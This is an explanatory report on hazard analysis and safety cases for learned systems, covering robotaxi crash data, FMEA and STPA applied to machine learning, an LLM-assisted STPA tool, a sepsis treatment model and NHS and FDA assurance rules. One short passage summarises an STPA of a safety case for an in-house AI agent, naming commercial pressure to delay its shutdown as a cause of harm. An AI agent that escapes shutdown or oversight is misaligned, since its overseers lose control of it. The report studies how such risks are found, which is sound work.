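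Outsiders can also assess safety by counting crashes, without relying on the safety case. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, analysed federal data on about 50 million driverless miles that Waymo's cars covered from 2021 to 2024. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the cars had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The two groups drove on different roads, though. Waymo's cars kept off highways, where crash rates are typically lower, which makes their record look worse in this comparison. They also drove more on slow streets, where crashes tend to be less severe. Half of their crashes happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. These data are better evidence of overall safety than any of the audits provide,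 but they became available only after the cars had driven the miles, and there can still be a serious hazard that nobody has logged even when the average is good.

Individual incidents are more useful for finding such a hazard. By February 2026, two US agencies had opened investigations into Waymo after one of its cars struck a child near a school and others drove past school buses that were loading or unloading. Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer cited the independent audit in written testimony to the Senate that month. The audit supports the claim that Waymo manages its safety case in an orderly way. An investigator looking into the school bus incidents would need to know whether the safety case listed that hazard, what Waymo had done about it, and which tests had convinced Waymo that the mitigation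 worked.

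## Two hazard-analysis methods tried on learned systems

An investigator can find a hazard in a safety case only if somebody thought to include it. SMIRK's developers identified their two hazards in a workshop, and AMLAS begins after hazards have been identified. The hazards a workshop identifies depend on who attends and what they think of, so engineers in older industries also use methods that take them through every part of a system in a fixed order, including the parts that don't worry them.

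Researchers have tried two of these methods, FMEA and STPA, on learned systems. Analysts use FMEA, which dates from the 1940s, to look for ways each part can fail. The engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2004 that accidents in complex systems often come from poor control over parts that are each working as designed. STPA is based on her theory, so analysts use it to look for unsafe control actions.

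### FMEA and its ratings

A team doing an FMEA writes a row for each way a part or step can go wrong. The row gives the effect of the failure, its cause and the controls that might detect it, and the team scores each of these from 1 to 10. Severity rises with the harm, and occurrence with the likelihood of the cause. The detection score rises as detection gets harder, so a 10 means that the existing checks will almost certainly miss the failure. The product of the scores is the risk priority number (RPN):

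RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The RPN ranges from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the highest first. This can put a nuisance ahead of a fatal failure. A failure that kills someone, but is rare and fairly easy to detect, might score 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, while a nuisance with middling scores gets 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The scores are also rankings rather than measurements, so a failure with an occurrence score of 6 need not be three times as likely as one with a 2. A sensible team reviews every row with a high severity, whatever its RPN.

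In 2020, Raji and colleagues drew on FMEA in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a framework for companies that audit their own algorithms. The self-driving truck developer Torc and the testing company TÜV Rheinland produced a more detailed version in 2025. Their paper, *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, adapts the kind of FMEA that manufacturers use on production lines, treating training as the production process and the model as its product. Schmitt explained the premise at Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*: "if we have a quality process we'll have a quality model".

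Their process has eleven steps. The table gives one of the failures they list for each step, with the mitigation they suggest.

| Step | Possible failure | Suggested mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | Late requests lead to outdated data, for example from the wrong season | Specify the season, place and time of day |
| 2. Collect data | Data gathered by hand do not match the request | Automate collection and monitor it |
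| 3. Ingest data | A security breach exposes sensitive data | Encrypt the data and control access |
| 4. Validate data | Corrupt data reach training | Check the data automatically against a fixed format |
| 5. Preprocess data | Poor handling of missing values introduces bias | Use standard cleaning procedures |
| 6. Train model | The model fits its training data too closely | Check performance across different subsets of the data |
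| 7. Tune model | Irrelevant inputs reduce accuracy | Remove them |
| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single measure of performance | Use several |
| 9. Deploy model | The model learns something wrong while in use | Switch off learning in the field |
| 10. Validate model | The test data derive from the training data | Collect an independent test set |
| 11. Analyse feedback | Performance drifts and nobody notices | Monitor for drift and set safety indicators |

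The template already lists failures, causes and controls. The team adds the ratings, because severity depends on what the model will do in a particular vehicle. In this invented example, a team building a pedestrian detector for a truck completes a row for step 2.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guide word | Too little |
| Failure mode | The training set has too few pedestrians at night |
| Effect | The detector misses people on unlit roads, and the truck does not brake |
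| Severity | 10 |
| Cause | Collection crews work only day shifts |
| Occurrence | 6 |
| Current control | An engineer looks through a sample of images once a month |
| Detection | 7 |
| RPN | 10 × 6 × 7 = 420 |
| Action and owner | The head of data collection adds night shifts and blocks training until 30% of pedestrian images come from after dark |
| RPN after the action | 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 |

Severity stays at 10 because hitting a pedestrian is as bad as it was before. The 90% fall in the RPN reflects only what the team expects the action to achieve, and nobody has yet shown that the detector finds people in the dark. An auditor should ask for the miss rate at night and who collected the test images. If the same day-shift crews collected them, the detector could pass without being tested on a dark road. The columns that Schmitt and colleagues describe also don't include a hazard reference,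 a test result or a model version, so a team would have to add these before anyone could trace the row to a hazard log.

### What the table catches and what it misses

The template helps a team find errors in how it makes a model. A presenter at the Torc event described a failure that a team might blame on too little training data when the real cause was a systematic labelling error, which collecting more images would not fix. Checking each step separately gives the team a chance to find the right cause.

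Some of the ready-made links are weak. Schmitt and colleagues pair the choice of a wrong algorithm with automated tuning of its settings, which would not replace the algorithm. At the event, Schmitt gave a better remedy, which was to train two or three kinds of model and compare them. For inadequate feature engineering (preparing the model's inputs badly), they suggest recording every transformation, which helps someone find the mistake later but does not correct it. An auditor who only checked that every cell had an entry would miss these weaknesses.

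Harm that occurs when nothing has failed is a harder problem for any FMEA. An FMEA of the training process would have had no row for Uber's one-second pause or its decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking, because both worked as intended and neither was part of training. One of Torc's presenters, speaking as a safety assessor, said he would be unhappy with a team that used the template without a separate hazard and risk analysis. Another said the template was only one of many tools for finding hazards nobody has thought of.

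There is also little evidence yet of how well the template works. Schmitt and colleagues left a demonstration to future work. By the time of the event, Torc had spent several months applying the method to a real model, but the presenters gave no results.

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) provides a ready-made register that can serve a similar purpose. It lists 24 "AI hazards" compiled from the literature, including incorrect labels, data drift and an inappropriate degree of automation. Under the definition used so far, most of these are causes of hazards, since a wrong label harms nobody until it leads a system to miss something. The register shows when in development each problem arises, what kind of remedy it needs and whether the developers can deal with it alone. A team rules out the entries that do not apply, explains each exclusion in writing, and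 sets a test and an acceptable limit for each remaining entry.

Schnitzer and colleagues, most of whom worked at Siemens, tried the register in four hours of interviews about a neural network that detects dangerous faults in power grids. They ruled out discriminatory data because the network's only inputs are voltage and current. But they kept data drift as a hazard, partly because the network might perform differently in places with different climates. If it performs worse in one district, people there face a greater risk of wildfire, which seems similar to the problem they had ruled out. Their reason is written down, so an auditor can raise this objection. The interviews only simulated the team's decisions, so they do not show whether the register made the detector safer.

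### STPA and the control diagram

STPA has four steps, which the Tempe crash can illustrate. The analysts first list the losses that the people affected want to avoid, such as a pedestrian's death. They then list the hazards that could lead to each loss, such as the car heading for a person and not slowing enough. They also decide what the system includes, which here would be the car, its operator and the company, but not the pedestrian.

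The next step is to draw a control diagram. It has a box for each controller, with the most powerful usually at the top. Arrows pointing down are control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback. A simplified diagram of Uber's test programme would contain these links:

| Controller | Control action | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set the crew size and the rules on phones | Operators | Cabin footage |
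| Engineers | Set the braking limits and the one-second pause | Driving software | Operators' reports of odd behaviour |
| Operator | Takes over the steering and brakes | Car | View of the road, warning sound |
| Driving software | Steers and brakes | Car | Radar, lidar and cameras |

For each control action, the analysts then ask what could go wrong if the controller did not take it, took it when doing so was unsafe, took it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped it too late or too soon. With hard braking, the car might fail to brake for a person, brake needlessly with another car close behind, brake a second too late, or release the brakes before the person is clear.

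In the last step, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. Every controller has a process model, which represents the thing it controls, and a rule for choosing actions. Either can be wrong, and feedback can be missing. Late braking in Tempe had several such causes, including a process model that left out mid-block pedestrians, a warning that sounded only after the pause, and cabin footage that managers seldom watched. The analysts then derive a safety requirement from each cause, for instance that the warning must sound as soon as the pause begins.

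The questions would have led an analyst in 2017 to the pause, because they cover the timing of control actions and apply even when nothing has broken. This is easy to see after the accident, and the analyst would still have had to diagram the system correctly and take the answers seriously.

### Both methods on one image generator

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) make the most direct comparison of the two methods on a learned system in *Beyond the ML Model*. They applied both to a product that generates images from text, after interviewing eight people who develop or evaluate such models and holding workshops with 15 artists. They analysed the preparation of training data, the combination of the model with its safety filters, and a film-maker's use of the finished product.

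The methods came out level on numbers. Across the three stages, FMEA produced 47 ways of failing and STPA produced 47 unsafe control actions. Many of the findings overlapped, but STPA also identified problems between teams:

| Problem | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| A filter lets sensitive material into the training data | Found | Found |
| A filter removes so much that too little data remains | Found | Found |
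| A filter for foreign languages removes new English words | Found | Found |
| The team responsible for ethics sends its filtering requirements too late | Not reported | Found |
| The product team never sees the results of the filter on finished images | Not reported | Found |

The finding about new English words shows that a methodical search can reveal unfamiliar problems. New words often come from marginalised groups, so a model trained without them may be of little use to artists from those groups. Both methods led Rismani and colleagues to this problem, and they knew of no earlier discussion of it.

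The late requirements show more clearly how the methods differ. For the data stage, the FMEA covered six filtering operations, taken from a published description of another image generator's training data. Handing over the requirements was not one of the six, so the FMEA table had no row for it. A team could have added one, and Torc's template does include late data requests. FMEA can therefore find a communication failure if someone lists the communication as a step. The communication is harder to overlook in STPA because the analysts have to draw who instructs whom.

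One weakness of the comparison is that the same researcher led both analyses using the same information, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. The overlap is therefore weak evidence of how many hazards both methods missed. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they checked their findings against published work rather than against a real product's failures. Each method took 10 to 12 hours per stage, or 60 to 72 hours in all, which is a short time for what they describe as an illustration rather than a full analysis.

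An FMEA of SMIRK's training data might have listed too few people in work clothes, but the team would probably have worried about the detector, when the real problem was the guard. STPA leads to the guard more directly, because rejecting a detection is a control action and the analysts would have to ask when doing so is unsafe. The team could not have learned from either method how often the guard would reject the construction worker. For that, they needed a test with results for each person.

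Rismani and colleagues summarise earlier studies of practitioners, which found that companies often assess the social and ethical risks of their models ad hoc. The people responsible often lack resources and incentives, and many know little about the models. They have asked for a more systematic approach, but the studies also concluded that safety methods would need organisational support. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the people who run a process could do its FMEA, while STPA needs someone with a view of the whole system and should start earlier.

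### Adapting STPA to learned systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, then tested whether STPA needs major changes for AI, using three very different systems. The first was a linear regression model, being designed in the Netherlands, that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, to set insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third was a generative image model for storyboards. Many generative image models use the transformer, the type of neural network also behind chatbots. For each system they drew three control diagrams, covering different stages of development and use.

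The four steps worked for all three systems, and the researchers turned their experience into a guide called PHASE. Most of the adaptations change what analysts look for. PHASE counts not only injury and damage as losses, but also poor performance and social harms, such as the loss of privacy or of a patient's autonomy. It also suggests where to draw the boundary of an AI system. The researchers found that unsafe control actions tended to come from a malfunction, a poor decision by a developer or user, or a communication failure.

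The sepsis system had problems that a check of the model's accuracy could miss. The system is supposed to warn doctors before they suspect an infection. If the data team includes a clinical measurement that already reflects a doctor's suspicion, the model could look accurate in tests but give no useful warning. The alarm's place in the control diagram also depends on hospital policy. It is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm controls the doctor and a false alarm becomes an unsafe control action.

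Analysts using PHASE can draw a boundary around training, where developers choose the data and the design, but Rismani and colleagues found it difficult to draw one around the model itself, because developers do not control what it learns. Analysts can add a change in an insulin controller's behaviour to the diagram only after someone has noticed it. They can use STPA to show that nobody is watching for such changes, but they need tests and monitoring to find the changes themselves.

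The evidence for PHASE comes mainly from its creators' own use of it. They checked their findings with experts and against the literature, and four graduate students tried an early draft. They did not measure how many known hazards PHASE finds, or whether two teams using it would agree. They also warn that a company could use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design.

### STPA for frontier models

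Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have relied on less formal methods. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that some of their safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but none described a systematic way to identify hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent working inside its developer's company, and found both technical causes of harm and organisational ones, such as commercial pressure to delay a shutdown.

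This is only modest evidence for the method. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so it was bound to have gaps. The demonstration followed one of 18 hazards and used no company's internal information. Mylius also accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

The case for traceability is stronger. Analysts record which hazards each unsafe control action could cause, so they can trace a loss to its causes and mitigations. When the system changes, they can see which parts of the analysis to review. This would help with the problem of retraining, provided somebody treats a new model version as a change to the system.

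Mylius considers several objections, including that STPA is slow, expensive and subjective. The main counterexample on cost is a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. Google estimated that fixing them in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Subjectivity is harder to avoid, though numerical methods also work poorly for unprecedented events. Mylius proposes that an AI company give one or two people a single threat to analyse, compare their findings with its existing list of hazards, and record the cost. This would be useful because any new hazard would show that the company's list was incomplete.

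Mylius also argues that a developer needs a systematic method to be highly confident that it has missed no significant risk. That is reasonable, but using STPA does not provide this confidence. It ensures that someone has asked the same questions about every control action in the diagram, but it does not cover anything left out of the diagram.

### When a language model drafts the analysis

Asking those questions about every control action is tedious, and Mylius suggests that language models could do some of the work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) presents a tool that uses one this way. An engineer supplies a short description of a system, and the model proposes losses, hazards and controllers. Ordinary code then creates a slot for each of the four ways a control action can be unsafe, so ten control actions give 40 slots. The model must fill each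 slot with an unsafe action or a reason why none applies. Eight automatic checks look for problems such as missing links, unverified safety standards and requirements too vague to test.

For every call to the model, the tool's audit log records the time, the model, its settings and a hash of the prompt and the response. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if anyone alters the text. A separate run manifest records the versions and settings for the whole analysis, with hashes of the system description and of the principles the model had to follow. If an automatic check finds an error, the tool will not produce a PDF or send the report by email unless the engineer gives a written reason, which goes into the manifest.

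These records would help an auditor establish which model produced a hazard log and whether anyone had changed the instructions. By default, though, they store prompts and responses only as hashes. An auditor can use a hash to confirm that a saved prompt is genuine, but not to recover a prompt that nobody saved.

Tetteh and colleagues tested the tool with 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation or leaving out a type of unsafe action. They scored 300 responses on a scale from 0 to 2. The average score rose from 1.03 with no principles to 1.85 with 21 principles written for safety analysis, and the share of requests that the tool handled fully safely rose from 10% to 80%. General principles about being helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference, with an average of 1.05. This is good evidence that specific instructions improve how the tool behaves,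 although the researchers wrote the scoring rules themselves.

They also had the tool analyse its own design to see whether it would identify eight safeguards that such a tool needs, including the audit log and a fixed model version. A stronger pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, covered all eight between them, while GPT-4o and its smaller version covered three. But the researchers measured coverage by searching for key phrases, which rewards longer texts. When they gave the weaker pair a longer description of the same tool, with no new components, its coverage rose from three to eight. They also report that an early run suggested coverage jumped with the full set of principles, but the jump disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings.

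This evidence does not show whether the tool finds more hazards or only writes more. On three conventional systems (an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller), GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The shorter lists may have serious omissions, or the longer ones may be repetitive. No safety engineers had independently scored the results, so nobody knows how much of the difference comes from each. Newer models would probably write fuller analyses, but those would also need independent scoring.

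Longer lists also take longer to review. At five minutes an entry, 183 entries take about 15 hours, which is more than Rismani and colleagues needed to do a small STPA by hand. A tired reviewer may approve a plausible entry without thinking, and a serious hazard could go unnoticed among the duplicates.

The slots stop the model from skipping a question about a control action it has listed, but the model also proposes the controllers. If it leaves out the operator's supervisor, the code creates no slots for the supervisor and the analysis still looks complete. In one test, a model's answers were cut off in eight slots, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The log records this technical fault, but someone who read only the report could mistake it for a judgement that there was no hazard.

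For now, such a tool is best used to produce a second list of hazards for engineers to compare with one they have already written. A fair test would need a system whose hazards experts have identified but never published, because a model's training data will include accounts of well-known accidents such as the one in Tempe. Reviewers who did not know where each entry came from could then count the real hazards that only the tool had found and the hours they spent rejecting false entries.

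## Clinical AI: from a dangerous dose to a retrained model

Finding a hazard makes a system safer only if someone then changes the system. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) documents such a change in the AI Clinician, a learned system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection in which organs begin to fail. The study followed parts of AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case, and tested a 2018 proof of concept on old hospital records. The system's developers did not intend that version for use on patients.

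Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little of either can starve the organs of blood, while too much can cause bleeding, a stroke or a harmful build-up of fluid. Doctors disagree about the right balance. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020), they traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) above 65 millimetres of mercury, but a single target no longer seems right for every patient.

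The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning on intensive-care records to learn which of 25 combinations of doses to choose. It received a positive reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and a negative one if the patient had died. The reward depended only on this final outcome, so it included no separate penalty for dangerous doses.

### Four hazards as conditions in the records

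The researchers had no agreed safety limits and no realistic simulator to find them with, so they relied on clinical experts and published studies to define four hazards, covering underdoses and overdoses of the two treatments. They then wrote each hazard as a condition that a computer could check in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from Boston. Their data contained 984,269 decision points.

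| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Patient met the condition | Doctors made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Low blood pressure goes untreated | Mean pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 times | 15,630 times (54%) |
| B. Treatment raises blood pressure that is already high | Mean pressure above 95 | Highest dose of vasopressor | 118,869 times | 2,986 times (2.5%) |
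| C. A patient who probably lacks fluid gets none | Mean pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 times | 356 times (54%) |
| D. A patient with too much fluid gets more | Mean pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of excess fluid, central venous pressure of 15 or more | Highest dose of fluid | 9,409 times | 3,517 times (37%) |

Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart. Festor and colleagues call it a poor guide to how much fluid a patient needs, but it was the best one in the data. They also repeated the analysis with a range of blood-pressure limits, because no clear limits separate low, normal and high blood pressure.

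Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time. They did so more often when the patient was less ill in other respects, so some doctors may have chosen to tolerate it. Some patients were probably dying and no longer receiving active treatment, although the researchers had tried to exclude them. Similarly, doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages. The records do not give the doctors' reasons, so each count in the table includes both mistakes and sound decisions.

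The AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe decisions than the doctors for hazards A, B and D. Hazard C was rare, and the difference there could have been due to chance. These results are weak evidence that the model was safer, because the doctors could see things that the records left out. Comparing two versions of the model is fairer, since both worked from the same data.

### Adding the hazards to the reward

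Festor and colleagues created a second version of the model by changing the reward. The new reward subtracted 30 points whenever a doctor's recorded decision met one of the four conditions. They chose this figure by trial and error because it was large enough to change the model's recommendations. They then retrained the model with Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action from recorded sequences of decisions. The retrained model could still recommend a hazardous dose, but only if the expected benefit outweighed the penalty.

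| Source of the decisions | Decisions that met any of the four conditions | Share of all decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original model | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Retrained model | 18,929 | 1.92% |

The retrained model recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, possibly because of the penalty for leaving low blood pressure untreated. A reader can therefore trace hazard A from a clinical concern to a measurable condition, a change in the reward, a change in the recommendations and a new count. The study sets this out like a small hazard log, with columns for the harm, the change to the model, the new evidence and the remaining doubts.

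Retraining brought a modest improvement, removing 1,150 hazardous recommendations, or about 6% of the original model's total. The 12% reduction that the researchers emphasise compares the retrained model with the doctors. The doctors' total needs checking, because the counts for the four hazards add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. A typing error could explain the difference, as could decisions that met two conditions.

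An auditor would also object that these totals come from the training data, whereas AMLAS calls for a final test on data that the developers have not seen. 18,929 hazardous recommendations remained, because a penalty discourages a dose without forbidding it. The way the model groups patients may have contributed. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) reports that the AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups before suggesting doses. If a patient with a pressure of 54 is in the same group as one at 60, the model cannot treat them differently, though only the first meets the condition for hazard A.

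The effect on patients is also uncertain. The researchers used the records to estimate how much reward each version would earn if doctors followed it. The estimate fell from 99.5 for the original model to 90 for the retrained one, compared with about 0 for the doctors' own decisions. The researchers conclude that safety improved without much loss of performance. However, some of the fall was inevitable because the retrained model's estimate includes the new penalties, so nobody can tell from these numbers whether that model would save fewer lives. Scoring both versions with the original reward would have made this clearer.

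Later research on the AI Clinician examined how doctors respond to its advice, which the 2022 study had left out. Their response matters because a hazardous recommendation harms a patient only if somebody acts on it. For the 2023 experiment, researchers prepared 24 patient scenarios, including some where the system's suggestions resembled the doctors' original decisions and others where they matched for only one of the two treatments. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, concludes that most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment still comes from past records, and that systems acting without supervision would need stronger evidence.

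### The risk management file

Medical device companies routinely have to keep this kind of record. They generally follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (Van Vroonhoven, 2022) explains the standard's six steps. The maker writes a plan, assesses the risks, controls them, evaluates the overall remaining risk, reviews whether it has carried out the plan, and keeps collecting information once the device is in production and use.

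The risk management file contains or points to every record from these steps. For each hazard, a reader must be able to trace the risk analysis, the decision about whether the risk was acceptable, the measures that control it and the evaluation of the remaining risk. Van Vroonhoven explains that this rule is meant to ensure completeness, because it lets the maker check that it has dealt with every hazard it identified.

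The standard distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the hazard. With the AI Clinician, a wrong recommendation would be the hazard, and the hazardous situation would begin when a doctor followed it. The distinction helps a maker see where a mitigation acts. Retraining makes the wrong recommendation less likely, while a warning to the doctor makes the patient less likely to receive the dose.

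The maker must also set its criteria for acceptable risk in the plan, before it knows how much risk will remain. This makes it harder to relax the criteria after a disappointing test. Many makers use a chart that combines severity with probability, but van Vroonhoven warns that a chart alone is not enough, because the criteria must also reflect regulations and relevant standards.

### Two safety cases for one product

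A maker cannot foresee everything about how a particular hospital will use its product. The National Health Service (NHS) in England therefore has two standards for the safety of health software. DCB0129 applies to the maker, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other organisation that uses the product. Both also cover software without AI, such as ordinary patient-record systems.

Each standard calls for a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, which summarises the safety case. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (2022) contrasts safety cases with a compliance-based approach, in which people assume a technology is safe because it follows certain technical standards. A maker can use one safety case for all its customers, but every hospital has to assess the product in its own setting.

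Each organisation also appoints a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists tasks the officer may carry out or oversee, such as running hazard workshops, judging the evidence for each mitigation and reviewing the hazard log.

Hospitals copy some mitigations from the maker's hazard log into their own. Concentric, which makes software for recording patients' consent to treatment, publishes a *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* for its customers. The template has a section for the mitigations that the hospital must carry out, which the hospital can fill in from Concentric's hazard log. Without this step, a maker could rely on staff training that the hospital did not know it had to provide.

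### A hazard-log entry for a note-taking tool

AI note-taking tools, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, show why both organisations need to be involved. One hazard is that the tool may invent a finding. All the details and numbers in the following entry are hypothetical, and the ratings use words from van Vroonhoven's sample chart.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The draft note contains an examination finding that nobody made |
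| Example | The note records "chest clear", but the doctor did not listen to the patient's chest |
| Cause | Notes about coughs usually include a chest examination, so the model supplies the usual result |
| Harm | Another doctor trusts the note, rules out pneumonia and treats the patient too late |
| Rating before mitigation | Severity critical, probability occasional: unacceptable |
| Maker's mitigation | Software removes any finding that it cannot match to words in the transcript |
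| Maker's evidence | No invented chest findings in 600 test consultations without a chest examination |
| Hospital's mitigation | The doctor checks and signs every note before it enters the patient's record |
| Hospital's evidence | In a trial, doctors caught 35 of 50 false findings planted in draft notes |
| Rating after mitigation | Severity critical, probability remote: investigate further reduction |
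| Owners | The maker's head of engineering and the hospital's head of clinics |
| Status | Open; applies to model version 3.2; repeat both tests after any update |

As in the earlier FMEA example, the mitigations lower the probability but leave the severity unchanged. Somebody still has to check that "remote" is a fair description of that probability. With no failures in 600 tests, the maker can claim with 95% confidence only that the tool invents a chest finding in fewer than 0.5% of such consultations. If the hospital has 40,000 of them a year, that allows up to 200 false notes. Doctors missed 30% of the planted findings, so as many as 60 false notes a year might reach patients' records, though the true number could be far lower.

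Even this calculation assumes that doctors check their notes as carefully in routine work as they did in the trial. Like Uber's operator, they have to stay alert for an error that seldom occurs. The hospital could occasionally plant false findings, with suitable safeguards, to see whether doctors still catch them.

The maker's mitigation also has weaknesses. If the doctor says "I would normally listen to your chest", the software might treat those words as evidence of an examination that never took place. It might also remove a genuine finding because the transcript garbled the doctor's words. A missing finding can harm a patient too, so it needs its own entry and test. SMIRK's developers faced the same problem when their guard against ghost braking caused the system to miss more pedestrians.

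### How many tools have the documents

Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, investigated how often this work is done in England. In February and March 2025, they sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations, including hospital and ambulance trusts and the boards that oversee local services. They asked how many digital tools each organisation used and how many of those tools had the two safety case reports. By June, 204 had replied, and 178 of them gave a total number of tools. Those 178 reported 14,747 deployments in total, with each product counted once for every organisation that used it.

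| Safety case reports | Share of deployments with usable data |
|---|---|
| Both the maker's and the user's | 17.3% |
| Only the maker's | 8.7% |
| Only the user's | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The percentages do not add up to exactly 100 because not every organisation answered every question. The median organisation had both reports for 25.6% of its tools, compared with 17.3% across all deployments, so organisations with many tools tended to document a smaller share of them. Thirteen organisations reported having both reports for every tool, including one with 50 tools, so full compliance is possible at a moderate scale.

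Oskrochi and colleagues counted 5,982 deployments without any documented assurance and, by extrapolation, estimate that there are more than 10,000. Their figures cover all digital tools and do not show how AI tools compare with the rest. The organisations also interpreted the question differently. Some hospital trusts counted only three tools, while another counted 1,115, and one respondent included only its five core patient-record systems.

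A tool with a missing document may still be safe, and someone may have assessed it. One organisation said that suppliers should provide the maker's document by default but that it kept no record of whether they had. Others had older systems that they planned to assess at the next upgrade. A council of clinical safety officers has argued that systems with a long record of trouble-free use probably pose less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply that faults can remain hidden for years. In one case, errors in a tool that calculates patients' risk of heart disease and stroke went undiscovered or uncorrected for seven years and affected at least 260,000 people.

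The study also did not examine the quality of the existing documents. Its researchers know of safety cases copied from another organisation or barely adapted from a template. They add that clinical safety officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online. That is very little preparation for questioning a supplier's tests of a language model.

Nobody monitors compliance centrally, though NHS England reviews some products itself. Its *Clinical Safety* describes an assessment in which NHS England's safety group must approve the supplier's hazard log and safety case report before it authorises a release. For most of the tools in the study, the organisation that uses them is responsible for this review.

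The legal duty is also weaker than Oskrochi and colleagues suggest when they call both standards legal requirements. Health bodies currently have to "have regard to" the standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow stricter duties, which can also apply to suppliers, and future revisions of the standards will probably use these powers. NHS England acknowledges that the present versions do not adequately cover AI or ambient voice technology, the category that includes note-taking tools. A consultation on improving both standards closes on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

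### Documenting a model that will change

The last field of the invented entry requires new tests after every update. In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which can include retraining a model. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker describe future changes in its original application so the FDA can approve them in advance.

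The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects on benefits and risks. The 2024 edition set out the methods in more detail. For each change, the maker should explain how it will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and update devices already in use. A traceability table can link each change to these four sets of methods. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that departs from an approved plan may break the law.

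One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain its model to reduce false alarms. The plan allows this only if the new version still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original, within a margin the maker set beforehand.

Comparing each version with the original prevents small losses from accumulating. Suppose the original detects 95% of emergencies and the permitted loss per update is two percentage points. If the maker compared each version only with the one before it, five updates could reduce detection to 85% without any exceeding the limit. The FDA recommends comparing every new version with both the original and the one before it.

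In another version of the example, the retrained model also predicts emergencies before they begin, which might be useful. The plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so the maker would need new permission to advertise and use the ability. Similarly, a plan for the AI Clinician might have covered a penalty for the four hazards its developers defined. It would not automatically have covered giving fluid to patients with heart failure, a hazard that Festor and colleagues identified but did not include.

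If a new version fails its test and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker should record the result and not release that version. The maker may repeat the test if it finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan, such as a computer fault that spoiled the results. This is reasonable, but it also gives the maker a way to keep testing until the version passes. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, its chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. An auditor should therefore ask for every test result and the reason for each repeat.

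### Inspecting the records

Inspections are especially important for changes made under a plan, because the maker keeps the evidence in its own quality system and does not have to submit it before each update. If the maker later applies to change the device in some other way, it should summarise the earlier updates, but the FDA does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate.

The FDA changed its inspection method on 2 February 2026 (*Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) Compliance Programs*, 2026). The new method covers inspections before approval, routine inspections of products on the market, and inspections prompted by a particular concern (Mullen and Baumhardt, *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR*, 2026). Slides by Masley-Joseph, a senior adviser at the FDA, list the maker's risk management and risk-based decisions among the things inspectors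 evaluate. *FDA inspections under QMSR*, an article from Greenlight Guru, which sells quality-management software, goes further, describing the maker's own risk documents as the focus of the inspection.

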